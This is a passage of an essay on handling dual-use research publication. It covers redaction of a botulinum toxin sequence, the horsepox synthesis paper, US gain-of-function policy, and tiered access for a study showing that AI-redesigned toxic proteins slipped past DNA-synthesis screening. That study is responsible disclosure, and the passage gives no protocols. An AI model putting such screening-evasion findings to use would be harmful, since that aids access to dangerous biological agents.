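Harris knew of only two manuscripts that editors had rejected because they could not agree with the authors on removing sensitive information. One was about smallpox and the other about anthrax attacks. The smallpox paper appeared elsewhere.

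Redaction has succeeded when authors wanted it. In 2013 researchers at California's health department reported what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin, against which no antidote was known to work. They chose to withhold the genetic sequence, and the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published two papers without it. Several former and serving members of the biosecurity board, including Osterholm and Imperiale, discussed the decision in an editorial, *Redaction of sensitive data in the publication of dual use research* (Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues, 2013).

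Other researchers later found that existing antitoxins could block the toxin after all. The case therefore supports temporary restrictions, which editors can lift when the danger turns out to be smaller than first thought or a treatment becomes available. But secrecy also prevented readers who had only the published papers from using the sequence to check how dangerous the toxin was.

### The horsepox paper

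In January 2018 the journal *PLOS ONE* published a paper in which Ryan Noyce, Seth Lederman and David Evans described making horsepox, a virus thought to be extinct in nature, from synthetic DNA. They presented it as a possible basis for a safer smallpox vaccine. Critics feared that the paper would make it easier for someone to recreate smallpox, a related virus that the world had eradicated.

*PLOS ONE*'s committee for dual-use research decided that the benefits of publishing the horsepox paper outweighed the risks. *Science* had earlier declined the paper, partly because its new biology did not seem to justify the burden of a dual-use review. That refusal did not keep the results from the public, since only one journal had to accept the paper. *JAMA* encountered the same weakness when it alone demanded independent analysis of company trials, although it wanted outsiders to see more, whereas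 the critics of the horsepox paper wanted them to see less.

The paper also fell outside the US rules on dual-use research, because horsepox was not on the government's list and the team had worked in Canada with money from a private company. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* groups the case with the disputes over the 1918 virus and bird flu. In each case, editors and their advisers eventually chose to publish.

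### US policy since the dispute

The government responded to the bird flu dispute by trying to identify dangerous research before anyone wrote it up. Under a policy announced in March 2012, federal agencies had to check the projects they funded on 15 organisms and toxins for seven types of experiment, such as those that make a disease spread more easily. An agency could ask the researchers to change the experiment or agree in advance on how they would publish the results. In extreme cases, it could request redactions, classify the work or stop paying for it.

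NIH's first review covered 785 projects and identified ten as dual-use research of concern, seven of them on influenza. By June 2017, no agency had reported using redaction to reduce the risk from a project. A second policy, in 2014, also required universities and other institutions to review such work. A new charter in April 2012 removed the biosecurity board's explicit power to review specific experiments, so journals could rely on it less in the next dispute.

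In May 2024 the White House issued a broader policy that was due to replace the earlier ones on 6 May 2025. The day before that deadline, President Trump signed an executive order called *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. The order paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning certain experiments that make a pathogen more harmful or contagious, until a new policy was ready. It also ended support for such work in countries of concern, including China. Institutions that broke the rules could lose federal life-science grants for up to five years.

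The order gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy, and that deadline passed in September 2025 without a replacement. Researchers therefore had to follow a pause whose exact scope was still unsettled. The order also called for a plan to cover research without federal funding, which earlier policies had all left out. Such research is the closest parallel to the work of private AI companies.

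Outsiders also know little about how the government judges the risks. GAO, the US Congress's auditing agency, recommended that the health department share key information about its risk reviews of pathogen research with researchers, Congress and the public. The department neither agreed nor disagreed, but said it would work towards greater openness. These policies mainly give officials influence over publicly funded research, but no general power to stop a journal from publishing an unclassified paper.

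### Tiered access for a paper on AI-designed proteins

In October 2025 *Science* published *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, by Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues, under the kind of arrangement that officials had failed to create in 2012. Companies that make DNA to order use screening software to check whether a customer has requested part of a dangerous toxin or virus. Wittmann's team used AI to redesign known harmful proteins on a computer and found that the software missed many of the new versions.

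The team told the software's makers about the weakness and helped them fix it before publishing. Even after the update, the tools missed about 3% of the redesigned proteins that seemed most likely to work. The researchers did not make any of the proteins, so the test did not measure whether the designs were harmful in practice.

Anyone can read the paper, but some of its data and code would help someone get past the screening. *Science* therefore agreed to tiered access, under which only approved people can get the sensitive material. That material went to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit based in Geneva, which sorts the files by how dangerous they are. Applicants must say who they are, where they work and what they want the files for. Biosecurity experts help decide whether to approve them, and those approved sign an agreement on how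 they will use the files.

This arrangement avoids several of the problems that defeated the bird flu plan. The authors and the journal agreed before publication on who would choose the recipients, so nobody had to find an authority during a public dispute. IBBIS is not a US agency, so the Freedom of Information Act does not cover its files. Microsoft gave it an endowment to cover the costs. The plan also allows restrictions to be relaxed later and another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes.

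Wittmann and colleagues also had an easier case, because they had months to prepare and wanted the restrictions. The readers who most urgently needed their details were a fairly small group of screening companies, whereas the bird flu details might have been useful to health officials in dozens of countries. Approved applicants can still leak what they receive, and people who are turned down have to take more of the paper on trust. Because Microsoft, Wittmann's employer, paid for the system, IBBIS also needs to show that it treats the company's critics and competitors fairly.

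Other researchers have since proposed controls on biological data before it reaches a journal. In 2026 a group including Doni Bloomfield and Jassi Pannu suggested in *Science* that governments sort data into "Biosecurity Data Levels". Most biological data would stay open, but researchers would need approval to use a small class of new data that could help an AI model design a more dangerous virus. This would extend the idea of tiered access from a single paper to training data. Someone would also have to decide which data are dangerous, and the biosecurity board split 12 to 6 on that question for one manuscript.

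### How frontier AI differs

In the bird flu dispute, the journals' reviewers read the full manuscripts, including every detail the board later wanted to remove, so they could judge whether the experiments supported the conclusions. The argument was about how much everyone else should see. With a frontier AI paper, the withheld material is often the evidence reviewers would need to judge the claim.

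In 2012, officials could not find a way to send sensitive details to an open-ended group of scientists and health workers around the world. But small groups read the complete papers under secure conditions twice, first at the biosecurity board and then at WHO. The panel that Vishwarupe and colleagues propose for withheld AI evidence would need only secure access for a small group, which is much easier to arrange. An AI company therefore can't fairly cite the bird flu case as proof that confidential review is impractical.

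The board's members disagreed even with full access. They read the same manuscripts, questioned the authors and heard the same secret briefing, but a third of them still opposed publishing Fouchier's paper. An AI panel could similarly divide over whether a set of test results shows that a model is dangerous. Readers would learn more from a published vote with reasons on both sides, like the board's, than from a single sentence saying the panel found the evidence adequate.

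The parties' motives also differed. Fouchier and Kawaoka wanted to publish, and outsiders said the details were too dangerous. Other experts could read the details and test this objection, and some at the WHO meeting concluded that removing them would achieve little. An AI company that says its own evidence is too dangerous to share may be right, but the claim also protects it from criticism. Someone outside the company has to read the evidence to tell whether the danger is real.

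Once the papers were published, a laboratory with the right facilities and permission could also check Fouchier's or Kawaoka's results by repeating the experiments, without their help. Other researchers would need the developer to give them access before they could repeat a safety test on a closed model, even if the paper described the test in full.
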